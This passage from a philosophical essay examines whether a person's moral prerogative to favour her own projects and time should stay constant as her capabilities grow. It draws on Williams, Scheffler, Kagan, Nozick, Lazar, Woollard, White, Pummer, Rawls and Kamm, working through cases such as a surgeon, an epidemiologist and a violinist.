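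In a master's thesis on the objection, Nicholas Marshall (2025) reads Williams more narrowly still. He argues that Williams was concerned only with motives tied to a person's own ethical judgements about her projects and relationships, not with her other private desires. If Marshall is right, the epidemiologist must judge that the dictionary is worth her life's work, as well as badly wanting to finish it.

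A defender of constancy could use this to argue for a limited version of the view. As people become more capable, they may be morally required to give up more of their comforts, but not what their lives are about. This would explain why it seems wrong for the chemist to take the extra week while a thousand patients wait, and why it seems too much to ask the epidemiologist to abandon twenty years' work.

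However, the proposal has awkward results. Suppose two doctors are equally able. One lives for mountaineering and spends every free weekend climbing. The other likes gardening, old films and long lunches, but would not say that her life is about any of them. The proposal lets the climber keep her weekends but not the gardener, although each may enjoy them just as much. It is odd that being single-minded should entitle someone to keep her free time. A defender can reply that the gardener probably has commitments too, since Williams's list includes people and she shares her lunches with someone. But if a comfort counts as part of a commitment whenever it supports a friendship, the distinction between comforts and commitments will exclude very little.

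Some commitments also deserve no protection. Williams listed the pursuit of danger among the things a person can be committed to, and Scheffler described a mercenary so fond of fighting and adventure that he kills for whoever pays him most. The mercenary may be as wholehearted as George. Scheffler was unsure whether to say that such a man lacks integrity or that integrity is not enough, but either way he thought morality need not make room for the man's projects.

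Some also suspect that people who stand on their integrity care more about themselves than about those they could help. Williams answered this in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, which deals mainly with people who refuse to do something detestable for the sake of a better outcome. He argued that the charge attributes a particular motive to them. A man may act out of his great love for Isolde or out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan, and he is focused on himself only in the second case. Utilitarians can have the same fault if they care more about being benevolent than about the people who benefit.

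Under Williams's distinction, the epidemiologist isn't vain if she is thinking about verbs and vowels rather than her own devotion to scholarship. But that doesn't show that she may keep working on the dictionary. Williams noted that people can be selfish without thinking of themselves as selfish. The more lives her skill could save, the more natural it is to accuse her of ordinary selfishness, and her absorption in the dictionary is no defence against that charge.

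### Projects that depend on a talent

A gifted violinist raises a further difficulty, because her career depends on her gift. Suppose she has built her life around playing string quartets and is now good enough to earn enormous fees for film scores and corporate galas. She could give the money to hospitals, but the work would leave no time for quartets. If she played less well, nobody would offer her those fees, and she could play what she liked.

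It is unclear what constant latitude would mean for her. When she played badly, she was free to play quartets at home with friends, so she is still free to do that. A concert career was not an option then, so constancy does not obviously protect it now. To include the career, a defender of constancy has to describe the permission more generally, as a permission to pursue whatever her life has come to be about.

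She may still have grounds for complaint even though the talent that brings the demand also brought her the career, because nearly every project depends on some ability. The sisters could not compile a dictionary without an ear for languages, and George could not have faced his choice without training in chemistry. If that dependence removed protection, few commitments would be protected, even among people with ordinary abilities.

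Thomas Nagel discussed a similar case in a lecture that Kagan reviews. Someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist has a reason to practise, perhaps as strong as his reason to get rid of a headache. Other people have a reason to want his headache to stop, but little or no reason to care whether he practises. Nagel explained this by saying that the pianist has adopted the desire to play, whereas nobody chooses to dislike pain. If Nagel is right, adopted projects give reasons mainly to the people who have them, and when those reasons are strong enough, a person may favour his own projects over the general good.

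Kagan could not see why choosing a desire should make it a reason only for the person who has it. He suggested on Nagel's behalf that people may be responsible for the desires they adopt, so that others need not help to satisfy them. But if the violinist devoted herself to quartets knowing how much good her fees could do, a critic could likewise say that she has only herself to blame for what she would lose by giving them up. This criticism seems unfair to most musicians, who start as children and are deeply attached to their instruments long before anyone offers them a large fee.

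The violinist's talent also helps her case in a way that the epidemiologist's does not, because L is the *net* loss to others and the pleasure her quartets give audiences reduces it. This helps her only as far as her listeners benefit, so it would not help an equally devoted player whom nobody wanted to hear. A consequentialist could accept this as a reason to think that her playing does more good than it seems to, without granting her any prerogative.

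### Can a consequentialist have deep commitments?

Some consequentialists reply to Williams that their theory leaves people's commitments intact. Scheffler gives a version of this reply that he says owes much to conversations with the philosopher Peter Railton and to Railton's unpublished paper "Consequentialism and Integrity". On this account, consequentialism is a theory about which acts are right, which doesn't imply that people should have the theory in mind when they act. They should have whatever beliefs and motives lead to the best results. Sidgwick had already said that universal benevolence need not always be the best motive, even if universal happiness is the ultimate standard. Consequentialists should therefore want people to love their work and their families for their own sake if people do more good that way.

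A violinist with such motives plays because she loves her music, and does not regard it as one satisfaction among others. If she has never heard of the requirement to treat her projects in strict proportion to their impersonal value, it can hardly come between her and her actions. The reply distinguishes between whether a theory is true and whether it would be good for people to believe it, which makes it less strange that a moral theory could imply that people should remain ignorant of it. We already make this distinction elsewhere, since people who think that physicists should not pursue research into nuclear weapons do not think that the physics is false.

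Williams answered that the main point of asking which acts are right, especially for utilitarians, is to help people decide what to do. If utilitarians no longer have anything to say about how to decide, he thought, what remains is not worth calling utilitarianism. Rawls and Kurt Baier held that moral principles must be ones people could openly teach and acknowledge. Scheffler sympathised with the idea but did not rely on it, because a consequentialist can reject that condition, and a definition of "morality" cannot settle the matter. He thought the case for a prerogative did not depend on whether consequentialism undermines integrity. Even if the violinist can be a perfectly wholehearted musician in a consequentialist world, the independence of her point of view is still a reason to permit her to play when she could do more good another way.

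The reply also leaves capable people less room for private commitments than it seems to. Whether it is good for a person to have a commitment depends partly on what she would do without it. It may be best for the less capable sister to love the dictionary, since she would otherwise do nothing much better, but the world might be better off if the epidemiologist had never taken an interest in it. Consequentialists would then want people to have fewer private commitments as their abilities grow, much as Sidgwick's defence of self-interest permits only as much of it as is useful.

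Even when a capable person's commitment is the best one for her to have, acts that flow from it may still be wrong. The epidemiologist might do the most good over her life if she loves the dictionary, because the love keeps her sane and hard-working. But it doesn't follow that she acts rightly when she ignores a call for help one evening to finish the letter M. The only exception would be if her attachment were so strong that she could not answer the call, since consequentialists require only what a person is able to do. So Railton's reply may show that a consequentialist can have deep commitments, but it does not give her permission to act on them at the expense of the general good, let alone a permission that stays constant as her capabilities grow.

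### Kagan's demand for a rationale

Kagan accepted that people care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' impersonal value, but he could not see how this justified a prerogative. As he understood it, Scheffler's argument was that people typically do not promote the overall good, so morality should not require them to. This seems to restate the permission rather than justify it. People's anger at an insult is also out of proportion to the insult's impersonal importance, but nobody infers that they may take revenge. Kagan thought the argument, taken at face value, would lead quickly to egoism. Only an egoist treats a person's point of view as fully independent of the impersonal standpoint, so Scheffler also needed to explain why morality should make it partly but not fully independent.

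By contrast, Kagan thought it clear why a consequentialist should count the special hardship of abandoning one's projects, because that hardship affects how well a person's life goes. A defender of prerogatives can agree but reply that this does not show that everyone must always bring about the best outcome, and Kagan was careful not to say that it did. In the preface to the 1993 revision of his book, Scheffler wrote that the rationale for a prerogative seems "no less comprehensible or compelling" than the rationale for consequentialism, and he challenged consequentialists to defend their insistence that morality be purely impersonal. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that consequentialism needs no defence. It gives less support to keeping prerogatives constant as capabilities grow, because we cannot work out how much a capable person may keep for herself from the fact that the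 two positions have equally uncertain foundations.

Kagan made the same demand of other defenders, and one answer he rejected would easily have secured constancy. In a 1982 book on acts that go beyond duty, David Heyd claimed that reasons to pursue one's own ends and reasons to promote human welfare cannot be compared in strength. If so, the epidemiologist's reasons to help could never outweigh her reasons to work on the dictionary, however many lives she could save, and greater skill would leave her latitude unchanged. Kagan pointed out that Heyd could not then explain why anyone ever has to help, even when helping requires almost no sacrifice. If two kinds of reason cannot be compared, they remain incomparable even when one is very small, so a person who may always ignore the epidemic may also ignore a drowning child to keep his own shoes dry.

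Kagan suggested two ways Scheffler might supply what was missing, though he was not sure either would work. One was to argue that a genuine moral requirement must be able to motivate people, and that people cannot be sufficiently motivated to obey a general requirement to promote the good. This argument would not help the epidemiologist much, because people are often more willing to make a sacrifice when they can see that much depends on it. A requirement that would fail to motivate her when one life is at stake might well motivate her when thousands are.

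The other suggestion was that commitments and close relationships are valuable, and that people can have them only if morality leaves them some independence. This is a more promising argument for constancy. If the epidemiologist were ready to drop the dictionary whenever she found a slightly better use for her time, she would hardly be committed to it, and that would be just as true if she had no special skill. But she can be committed to it and still leave it for a serious outbreak, just as a doctor can leave dinner with friends for an emergency without caring less about them. However, if the outbreaks never stop and she never gets back to the dictionary, it is hard to say that her life is still about it.

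## Self-ownership and authority over one's own life

Self-ownership is the claim that each person has special authority over her own body, abilities and life, like an owner's authority over property. The doctor who likes gardening and long lunches can't defend them by how deeply she cares about them, as the epidemiologist can defend her dictionary, but she might say that her time and abilities belong to her and not to whoever could make the best use of them. If this authority grounds the personal prerogative, she can spend her Saturdays gardening simply because they are hers, without showing that this serves anything deeper.

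### Nozick on part-ownership of people

Robert Nozick gave the idea its best-known modern form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of the minimal state. He thought that owning something mainly means having the right to decide what happens to it. If others can make you do certain work for a number of hours, they decide what those hours are for, and Nozick concluded that this makes them part-owners of you. He extended this argument to taxes on earnings, because he saw little difference between taking what a person earned in five hours and taking the five hours.

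Nozick was writing about what people may force one another to do. If he is right, no hospital or government may conscript the surgeon on her evening off, whether she could treat two patients or two hundred. But people can have a right to do things they ought not to do. A man who refuses to throw his rope to someone drowning acts appallingly, even though the rope is his. So one could accept Nozick's whole argument and still think the surgeon does wrong by staying at home. To derive a prerogative from self-ownership, a philosopher has to show that a moral duty to help would threaten a person's authority over herself even if nobody enforced it.

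### Owning one's interests

Lazar (2020), in *Self-Ownership and Agent-Centered Options*, applies the idea of ownership to a person's interests. Because you own your interests, he argues, you are entitled to a say in how they are used, and this includes their use in moral reckoning. Whether they count for or against an act depends, at least in part, on your own choice. (He has also defended options by appeal to the moral status of persons, an argument closer to the separateness of persons.)

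Lazar's account would explain why people may be more generous than impartial reasoning allows. Suppose a surgeon gives up 5 units of well-being to spare a stranger a loss of 3. Total well-being falls by 2, so a consequentialist must say that she acts wrongly, and Scheffler's formula, read literally, implies the same. Most people would think her kind, if a little foolish. On Lazar's account, she may leave the 5 units out of the calculation because they are hers.

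He uses the same authority to explain why she may favour herself. When she goes in to work, she gives up her evening to help her patients recover, and because the evening is hers, she has a say in whether to give it up. It is still just as much hers when her skill grows and working that evening would help her patients more. But having a say doesn't mean she can always refuse, and how much she can refuse depends on how much of a say she has.

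### What it takes for a body to belong to someone

Woollard (2013) argues in *If This Is My Body* that something belongs to a person only if her needs and desires count for more than other people's in determining what people may do with it. A woman's car isn't really hers if others may drive off in it, or take it apart, whenever they need to. Woollard thinks the same is true of the woman's body. Warren Quinn had argued earlier that if people could damage someone's body whenever this would prevent greater harm to others, they would be treating it as common property.

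Woollard uses this idea to defend the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. In her main example, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital at once. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop the boulder with his car, but he would then be too late for the hospital. Most people think he may drive on. In another version, the boulder is blocking the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor. Most people think he may not do this, although in both versions one man lives and the other dies.

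Her later book *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) explains the difference as protection against two kinds of imposition. If Bob pushed the boulder, he would impose on Victor causally, by harming Victor to meet his own needs. If Bob's duty to prevent harm were as strong as his duty not to cause it, Victor's need would impose on Bob normatively, by determining what Bob may do with the things that belong to him. A person whose body was open to either kind of imposition would not really own it.

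This gives defenders of self-ownership a better response to the factory owner who dumps waste in rivers than a constant weight would. On Woollard's view, his time belongs to him for the same reason that the bodies of people downstream belong to them, so the reason to protect his leisure is also a reason to forbid the dumping.

It is less clear whether the view lets the surgeon keep the evening free. Woollard's condition is that an owner's needs must count for more than other people's, and a weight of just 1.1 would satisfy it. Read this way, the condition supports a prerogative of some constant weight above 1, which would not protect the surgeon's evening once k was large.

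The car example suggests an argument for more authority over one's own life. Suppose that neighbours may borrow a woman's car whenever they need it ten times as much as she does. If she has two neighbours, she will drive it most days. In a town of fifty thousand, somebody will always need it that much, so she will never get to use it. It would be odd to say that the car is still hers just because her needs count ten times as much. A surgeon whose skills are in demand at every hospital in the country is in the same position. If she can never spend an evening as she likes, her evenings are hardly her own. But this shows only that she must have some evenings to herself, not that she must keep as many as she had when fewer people needed her.

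### Subjection to other people's wills

In *The Centrality of One's Own Life*, White (2017) considers a different threat to a person's authority over her life. He contrasts two justifications for the attention people pay to their own interests. In his example, you are queuing alone at a cinema behind a stranger who is short of money. You could easily buy her ticket, but you buy yourself popcorn instead. On what White calls the discount rate model, which is Scheffler's, this is permissible because you may give extra weight to your own enjoyment. On the divided responsibility model, you had nothing to weigh, because making her life go well is primarily her job.

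White defends the second model by asking what would happen if everyone were equally responsible for everyone's well-being. Other people's obligations to you would then depend on what you had decided to do with your life. They would have to give you different help if you set out to sail around the world than if you took up slam poetry. Your choice of hobby would partly determine which of their own projects they could permissibly pursue.

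White thinks you can't solve this just by making sure that your project is worth what it demands of others. Suppose a friend has offered you a lift to a baseball game, and you will also need one home, which would take him right across town. Even if you are correct that your need will outweigh his inconvenience, it would be disrespectful to accept the lift there on that assumption without asking him, because he is entitled to his own view of what his evening is for. If everyone shared responsibility for your well-being, you would owe the same courtesy to everyone your plans might burden, and you would have to let strangers help decide how you live. White concludes that people can respect each other's autonomy and keep their own only if each takes the main responsibility for her own life.

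White points out that Scheffler's weight does not solve this problem, because even if you may count your own interests ten times over, what you must do still depends on the ends other people happen to adopt.

White's argument could strongly support constancy, because the problem he raises gets worse as people become more capable. A strict duty of beneficence would subject a cleaner who can help only her neighbours to their ambitions, and a billionaire who can help anyone to everyone's. If the objection to such a duty is that it subjects people to the wills of others, it applies more strongly to the billionaire.

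But the argument mainly protects her from having to support projects that other people have chosen, and the chemist's patients did not choose to be ill. White wants people to choose their ends against a background level of expected aid that doesn't depend much on which ends they choose. A duty to provide medicine for the sick nearly meets that condition, since people need antibiotics whatever ends they pursue, whether sailing or slam poetry. The most urgent claims on capable people are often for this kind of aid.

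White favours what Kant called an imperfect duty, which requires a person to make other people's well-being one of her ends but gives her discretion over when and how to promote it. He makes an exception for extreme cases like the drowning child, where doing nothing would cast doubt on whether she had adopted that end. A chemist who sunbathed while a thousand patients waited might well raise the same doubt. He also does not think someone could discharge the duty by dropping a dollar into a collection bucket, because the discretion exists to protect autonomy, not to make helping less demanding. On this view, a capable person therefore keeps her discretion, but White does not say how much she must give in total.

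### When helping costs the helper nothing

Becoming more capable often makes helping more lucrative. Suppose the hospital starts paying the surgeon so well for extra evenings that she is better off working, all things considered. Her cost of helping, C, is now zero or less, so the test L ≤ M × C fails whenever her patients would lose anything by her absence, whatever the value of M. A prerogative based on cost then does not permit her to go home, although she may feel that the evening is as much hers as before.

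In a 1991 article, Seana Shiffrin defended a permission based on the value of choice instead. She thought people need to be able to choose between different ways their lives might go without fear of doing wrong. If morality left them hardly any options, those who obeyed it could not, in a phrase White quotes, "create the content of their lives", and would exercise little besides their capacity for moral decision.

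White rejects this. He describes a student who gives up literature, and the city life she would have liked, to practise medicine in a poor rural area because she believes that anything else would be selfish. Her choice is hard, but he doesn't think her moral reasons make it less free. He also compares Shiffrin's worry with Joseph Raz's example of a woman whom a wild beast hunts day and night, so that she can think only about survival. White thinks someone trying to do what morality requires is in a different position, because she must consider the value of family, religion, privacy and much else to work out what she owes people. This is a good reply to the charge that a strict duty would narrow a person's thinking, but a weaker one to the student, who has thought carefully about the value of literature and will now have no time to read any.

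Pummer's *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy* (2025) develops a permission like Shiffrin's in more detail. In one case, you must choose between spending decades in medicine or in music. You would enjoy them equally, but in medicine you would save many lives, earn far more, and be better off overall. In another, you can save a stranger from a collapsing building by sacrificing your arms, and you will immediately receive stronger, more dexterous robotic ones. Pummer thinks it is permissible to decline to help in both cases, even though helping would be better for you as well as for others.

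He finds several other explanations insufficient. The difficulty of helping doesn't fully explain why you may refuse, because you could still refuse the new arms if a drug had made the sacrifice easy. The interruption of a personal project isn't enough either, since you may choose music without having such a project. A mere preference is also insufficient, because someone who can save a life by pressing a button must press it, even if he would rather not.

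Pummer's own explanation is that people have a permission to choose between alternatives that differ in their valuable features, as when music offers more scope for creativity and medicine offers more wealth. The permission is stronger the more the features differ and the more the person favours those of the option she picks. Even a slight preference is enough when the difference is large, as between two careers, but no preference is enough when the difference is tiny. Suppose two careers are identical except that one saves lives and they involve wearing glasses of different tints, red or green. Someone who doesn't care about the colour must take the career that saves lives. For the same reason, nobody may let a stranger die to keep their own shoes clean, at least if this is the only chance to help they will ever have.

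The strength of this permission depends on the person's alternatives and how she regards them, not on how many people need help. A musician's reasons to stay in music are equally strong whether she could save ten lives in medicine or a thousand. However, the reasons to help get stronger as the number grows, and Pummer does not say at what point they would override the permission.

Pummer's view also protects some choices much better than others. It gives little protection to the surgeon's single evening, since an evening off and an evening's work differ too little in quantity. The violinist who could play for films and corporate galas has a better case, because she is choosing what to do with her whole working life. The strength of her case depends on how different the two careers would be, and Pummer thinks that being a violinist is not very different from being a violist. He adds that helping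 can sometimes benefit the helper enough to remove her permission to refuse. A musician who could spend two years setting up a company that delivers medicine in poor countries may refuse if it would only make her rich, but perhaps not if it would also make her much happier and healthier and bring her many close friends. If music were her only passion and she could never return to it, he thinks she could refuse however much better off helping would make her.

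Pummer denies, though, that everyone must have a fixed portion of moral autonomy. If all of someone's choices were like the choice between red and green glasses, she would have no freedom to refuse, and he sees nothing wrong with that. His view therefore doesn't support constant latitude for its own sake.

### The inference to constancy

Suppose doctors find an antibody in a man's blood that could cure thousands of people. Their discovery doesn't make the blood any less his. Ownership seems to depend on how a thing is related to its owner, not on how useful it is to others. If a person's authority over her life works the same way, it does not lapse when her abilities become more useful, and a permission that rests on this authority should not lapse either.

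The argument also needs the premise that ownership alone determines the permission. The man may own his blood as fully as before yet have a much stronger duty to give some of it, because so many people would now die without it.

Victor Tadros makes a more basic objection, that self-ownership is a conclusion of moral argument and so cannot be its source. Saying that the man owns his blood may only summarize what others may do to him and what he may refuse them. In that case, his ownership settles whether he may refuse when thousands need him only if we have already included that permission in the summary, which assumes what we set out to prove.

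Woollard has a partial reply. She begins with a modest idea of belonging that most people accept and asks what it requires, rather than building a permission to refuse into ownership from the start. Someone who rejects the result must say that nothing really belongs to anyone, not even his own body. But the modest idea still leaves open how much more the owner's needs must count.

A defender of constancy could also concede Tadros's point. Self-ownership can be a conclusion and still be as stable as the premises behind it, so the defender would need to show that those premises don't change as a person becomes more capable. If people own themselves because we owe respect to anyone who can form plans and carry them out, a brilliant surgeon and a mediocre one have equal claims. But the brilliant surgeon's claim is less secure if the justification is that self-ownership generally makes people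 better off.

Others object that self-ownership depends on contingent facts. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has argued that we should treat a person's body as one useful resource among many, and Cécile Fabre has argued that justice applies to body parts much as it applies to material goods. On such views, people should control their own bodies only if this is a good way to secure something more basic, such as freedom or a decent life for everyone. For example, a blind person may need one of a sighted person's eyes more than the sighted person needs both. If someone's body is only a resource, an enormous increase in its usefulness could be a reason to change who controls it.

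One reply is that a person is a living body, rather than merely having one as she might have a car, so whoever uses her body without her consent is using her. This makes self-ownership less dependent on circumstances, but it mainly supports a claim against interference, like Nozick's. A duty to give blood would not by itself interfere with anyone's body.

Even people who regard self-ownership as basic may find it harder to uphold as abilities become more unequal. Left-libertarians combine self-ownership with an equal claim to natural resources or to freedom, and hope to compensate less able people with a larger share of external goods. That may work while differences in ability are modest. If a few people became vastly more capable than everyone else, there might not be enough external goods to make up the difference, and the only way to equalize freedom might be to make the capable work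 for others. Left-libertarians would then have to give up either self-ownership or the equal claim.

### Whether the limits tighten

Most defenders of this ground do not claim that an owner may always refuse. Lazar accepts limits on the options he defends, and Woollard thinks people must normally make substantial sacrifices to save strangers in emergencies in which they are personally involved. Woollard explains that limits are compatible with ownership because others may sometimes override a person's authority over what belongs to her and take it. But if they were allowed to take it whenever that was for the best, she would never have had that authority.

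If the limits depend on how much others stand to lose, they will bind capable people more often. The man with the antibody owns his blood as fully as his neighbours own theirs, but the sick have a reason to override his authority and not theirs. If his blood could cure people every week, they would have this reason every week. Each time, lives would be at stake, not just a marginal benefit, and he would still end up with little control over his own blood.

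One could stop the limits from tightening by making them depend only on what the owner would lose. Suppose he must help whenever he would lose less than 5 units by doing so, and may refuse whenever he would lose more. Becoming more useful to others would then not change what he must do in any single case. But a man who would lose 6 units would be allowed to let a million people die, while one who would lose 4 would have to help even to spare a stranger a loss of only 4.5. Few people would accept both results, and repeated small sacrifices could still take up the second man's life.

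So if the limits are at all plausible, ownership does not keep latitude constant, though it may entitle the owner to something in return for what she gives up. When a government takes a farmer's land for a railway, it owes her compensation because the land was hers. Likewise, patients who have a claim on the surgeon's evenings might owe her pay, thanks and some choice over which evenings she gives up, and they would owe her more as they called on her more often. However, if Pummer is right that she may care about choosing whether to help even when she gains by helping, no salary will fully make up for losing that choice.

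### Skills, fortunes and machines

Self-ownership applies most directly to native abilities. A singer's voice is part of her, and nobody else had a prior claim to it. Whether it covers trained skills is slightly less clear. A surgeon put years of effort into her skill, but she also learned from teachers, perhaps at public expense, and practised on patients. These people may have helped her freely, in which case the skill is hers, or on the understanding that she would use it for others. In that case, her duty to work comes from what she agreed to, not from how much good she can do.

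A fortune is a harder case. Woollard thinks that money and cars can belong to people in the same sense as their bodies, and she uses this to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. In her example, your accountant mistakenly believes that you want to give a tenth of your income to a poor village, and you stop him before he signs. The villagers die, but you have only allowed their deaths. Woollard would say the same if interest from your bank account had been feeding them for over a year and you then withdrew the money. If the money had belonged to the villagers, taking it would have been doing harm.

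Self-ownership alone does not establish a person's claim to wealth. People are born with their bodies but have to acquire wealth, so a rich man also needs a theory of how he came to own his wealth and how strong his claim is. Nozick thought people could come to own nearly unlimited wealth through fair exchange and gifts. Left-libertarians such as Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka accept self-ownership but think everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. On their view, a gifted surgeon could have a secure claim to her skill, while an heir whose money could save just as many people could have a much weaker claim to his inheritance.

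Self-ownership separates people whom the formula treats alike. If the surgeon and the heir would each lose 1 unit by sparing others a loss of 12, a weight of 10 requires both to help. A defender of self-ownership might excuse only the surgeon, which matches the common feeling that demanding a person's labour is worse than demanding her money. But self-ownership gives the least support to the prerogatives of very rich people, for whom the question of whether prerogatives should stay constant is most pressing.

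Machines widen the gap further. Suppose the surgeon buys a machine that can operate without her. She can now treat far more patients without being there, so she can't say she is protecting her own time if she leaves the machine idle all evening. Her authority over her life gives her a reason not to spend the evening operating, but much less reason to stop a colleague from using the machine while she is at the cinema.

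The line between a person and her equipment is not always sharp. An artificial hand that is joined to her nerves, and that she moves like a natural one, seems to be part of her, while the operating machine does not. The pill Rini imagined would also put a new ability inside a person's body. Self-ownership would seem to protect that ability but not an equally powerful ability to calculate that came from a rented computer, although the two might do as much good. Someone who finds this arbitrary may suspect that the person's time and attention are what deserve protection, whatever tools she uses.

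### Acting through other people

Much of a powerful person's capability comes from people who work for her. The head of a hospital with five hundred staff does not own their abilities, since they own themselves. But she can direct them to protect her interests, which raises the question of whether they can also use her prerogative.

Bazargan-Forward (2018) argues that a person has a right to vest her prerogative in a proxy, who may then do for her what would otherwise be wrong. In the paper's example, someone is drowning along with two strangers and can save either herself or the other two. She may save herself, because she may give extra weight to her own well-being. A bystander who has to choose between her and the two strangers has no such reason to favour her, but on Bazargan-Forward's account she can give him one by making him her proxy. The usual way of describing a prerogative suggests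 that she can't, and some philosophers would say that the permission applies by definition only to the person whose well-being is at stake.

Bazargan-Forward's proposal bears on two cases that Pummer describes. In the first, you are driving to an interview for a career in music, which you mildly prefer to medicine, although medicine would be better for you. You can save a life by giving a dollar to charity, but only if you slow down and miss the interview. Pummer thinks that you may drive on. In the second, you are driving a bus, and the person going to the interview is a stranger who boarded for free. Pummer thinks that you must now slow down, because your mild preference about a stranger's career does not give you a strong enough permission. If the passenger had hired you and asked you to act for him, the proposal might let you drive on, if it covers permissions based on choice and not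 only those based on well-being.

If a proxy only exercises a permission that someone already has, hiring more proxies does not enlarge that permission. A rich woman may have each of her hundred assistants give her interests as much weight as she may give them herself, but she still has only one prerogative. A proxy also keeps his own duties while acting for someone else. Even if the surgeon's secretary may turn away calls while she rests, her need for sleep does not excuse him from helping a child he finds drowning on his way home.

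Being able to send someone else can also narrow what a capable person may refuse to do. If a surgeon is the only person who can treat her patients, she can object that helping them would take up her evening. Once she can send a well-trained assistant, she only has to pay him, so her claim to her own evening no longer explains why she should not help.

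## The separateness of persons

Tadros objected that self-ownership only summarizes what people may refuse to do, without explaining why they may refuse. A possible explanation is that each person has only her own life, so a gain to someone else does not compensate her for her loss. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons. The idea became prominent through John Rawls's criticism of utilitarianism, which concerned the justice of institutions rather than how individuals use their free time.

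### Rawls on choosing for many as if for one

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999; first published 1971) starts with the ordinary case of someone who accepts a loss now for a larger gain later. Utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, accepting losses to some people whenever others gain more. Rawls quotes J. J. C. Smart, who says it is rational for me to choose a painful visit to the dentist to prevent my own toothache, and asks why it is not rational to choose a similar pain for Jones if that is the only way to spare Robinson a toothache. The obvious answer is that Jones would suffer the pain for someone else's benefit.

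Rawls thought utilitarians overlook this because they imagine an ideal spectator who sympathizes with everyone so completely that he feels their desires as his own. The desires then form a single system, which the spectator tries to satisfy as efficiently as possible, like a shopper deciding what to buy. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". In his view, it mistakes impersonality for impartiality. He thought a judgment is impartial if it follows principles that people would agree to without knowing their own talents or place in society, which doesn't require merging their desires.

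Ikeda (2010), in *ロールズの功利主義批判と「人格の区分の重視」*, a Japanese article on this criticism, argues that Rawls's main complaint is that utilitarians care too little about justifying their principles to each person, rather than that they support unfair policies. On this reading, anyone affected by an act or an institution may ask for reasons that she can accept from her own point of view, so it would not be enough to tell Jones that the total has gone up.

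### From institutions to personal choices

In the book's opening chapter, *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls warns that principles suited to a society's major institutions may not apply elsewhere. A surgeon deciding whether to go in to work is not designing an institution, so Rawls's complaint needs a further argument to support her prerogative.

Scheffler treats the complaints of Rawls and Williams as objections to two forms of the same supposed mistake. Rawls objects that utilitarians rank outcomes by total satisfaction, so small pleasures for many people can outweigh the ruin of a few people's lives. Williams objects that utilitarians require each person to bring about the highest-ranked outcome, whatever happens to her own plans.

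But a consequentialist can correct the ranking of outcomes and still require the surgeon to do whatever is best. If he gives extra value to benefits for the worst off, he goes some way towards meeting Rawls's complaint, but he may ask more of her than before, because the people she could treat are usually worse off than she is. Concern for fair distribution therefore does not by itself give her a prerogative.

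Rawls wrote briefly about the duties of individuals. He thought that everyone has a duty to help a person in need or danger if they can do so without excessive risk or loss. He also thought that people must bring about a great good if they can do it fairly easily, but are released from this duty if it would require considerable sacrifice. He noted that classical utilitarianism seems to contain no such exemption, but did not discuss the matter further.

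As Rawls words it, the exemption depends on what the helper would lose, not on how much good she could do. If helping required a heavy sacrifice, a brilliant surgeon would be as fully exempt as a mediocre one. But giving up one evening is not a heavy sacrifice, and the brilliant surgeon will more often be able to do great good by doing so. The exemption also has the fault of any rule based only on the helper's loss, which is that she could let a million people die if saving them meant a loss just large enough to qualify.

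Rawls's method might give a better answer than his brief remarks. He held that principles for individuals, like those for institutions, are the ones people would choose without knowing their own talents. People who didn't know whether they would be gifted surgeons or patients would have good reason to require a lot from surgeons, because losing one's health is much worse than losing an evening. But Rawls also held that people cannot agree in good faith to a principle that might leave them with an outcome they could not accept, so they might reject one that could take every evening of a gifted person's life. This reasoning supports a generous duty to help, with a limit on total sacrifice. It gives little support to keeping prerogatives constant as capabilities grow.

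### Lazar on moral status

Lazar argues in *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options* that having full moral status has two implications. First, a person's well-being matters, in that it can make an act permissible or required. Second, the person herself matters unconditionally, which means she can affect what people ought to do in ways that don't depend entirely on how much of her well-being is at stake.

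If the surgeon had to accept a loss of X whenever someone else would gain X + 1, what she must do would depend only on the two amounts, and it would make no difference that the loss was hers. Lazar says that she would then be a mere site for the realisation of value, like a cell in a spreadsheet that matters only for what it adds to the total. He argues that because people are more than this, she must be free to refuse at least some of these trades.

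She must also be free to make some sacrifices that lower the total. In Lazar's example, two people are crossing a desert, and the thirstier one gives the other their last drink of water. Lazar points out that the separateness of persons does not explain why the gift is permissible. It might even suggest that the thirstier man should not treat his companion's relief as making up for his own thirst. But if he matters unconditionally, his interests alone do not settle what he must do, and he may set them aside.

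This argument applies to more sacrifices than the argument from integrity does. Lazar observes that volunteering one evening every weekend or so would hardly threaten anyone's integrity, although many people consider it optional. The doctor who likes gardening and long lunches has the same moral status as her colleague who lives for mountaineering, so she too may refuse some small sacrifices without having to show that her life centers on a particular project.

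Utilitarians can reply that they do value people separately. Richard Yetter Chappell argues that a utilitarian can care about each person's well-being for its own sake and regret every loss, instead of treating people like banknotes, where two fives fully replace a ten. Lazar answers that regret is irrelevant. Someone who culls kangaroos to save the rest from starvation ought to feel uneasy about it, but he may still do it. With persons, Lazar thinks, the difference is in what we may and must do. He concedes that a utilitarian will reject the account of moral status behind this answer, but defends it by arguing that it explains more of ordinary morality than its rivals do.

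A critic might accept the account but think that it protects people only from one another. On this view, nobody may force the surgeon to lose X so that a patient can gain X + 1, but she is still required to accept the loss herself. Lazar considers this inconsistent, because such a requirement would already treat her as a mere site. He adds that if she had such a duty, other people could normally enforce it, for example through taxation. This second point is more convincing for money than for labour, since many people would object to forcing a surgeon to operate even if they were sure that she ought to.

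### Persons as ends in themselves

Frances Kamm defends a related view in *Non-consequentialism, the person as an end-in-itself, and the significance of status* (1992). She connects both the option not to maximize the good and restrictions on harming some people to help others to the idea that a person is an end in herself.

According to a review of Kamm's later book *Intricate Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks that rights reflect people's inviolable status as well as protecting their interests. Suppose morality let an agent violate Joe's rights to prevent similar violations of Jim's and Susan's. Kamm argues that all three would then have a lower status, because a person's status depends on what morality permits others to do to them, not on how useful they are. Jim and Susan would benefit in this case, but the same principle would let someone sacrifice either of them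 if the numbers were different.

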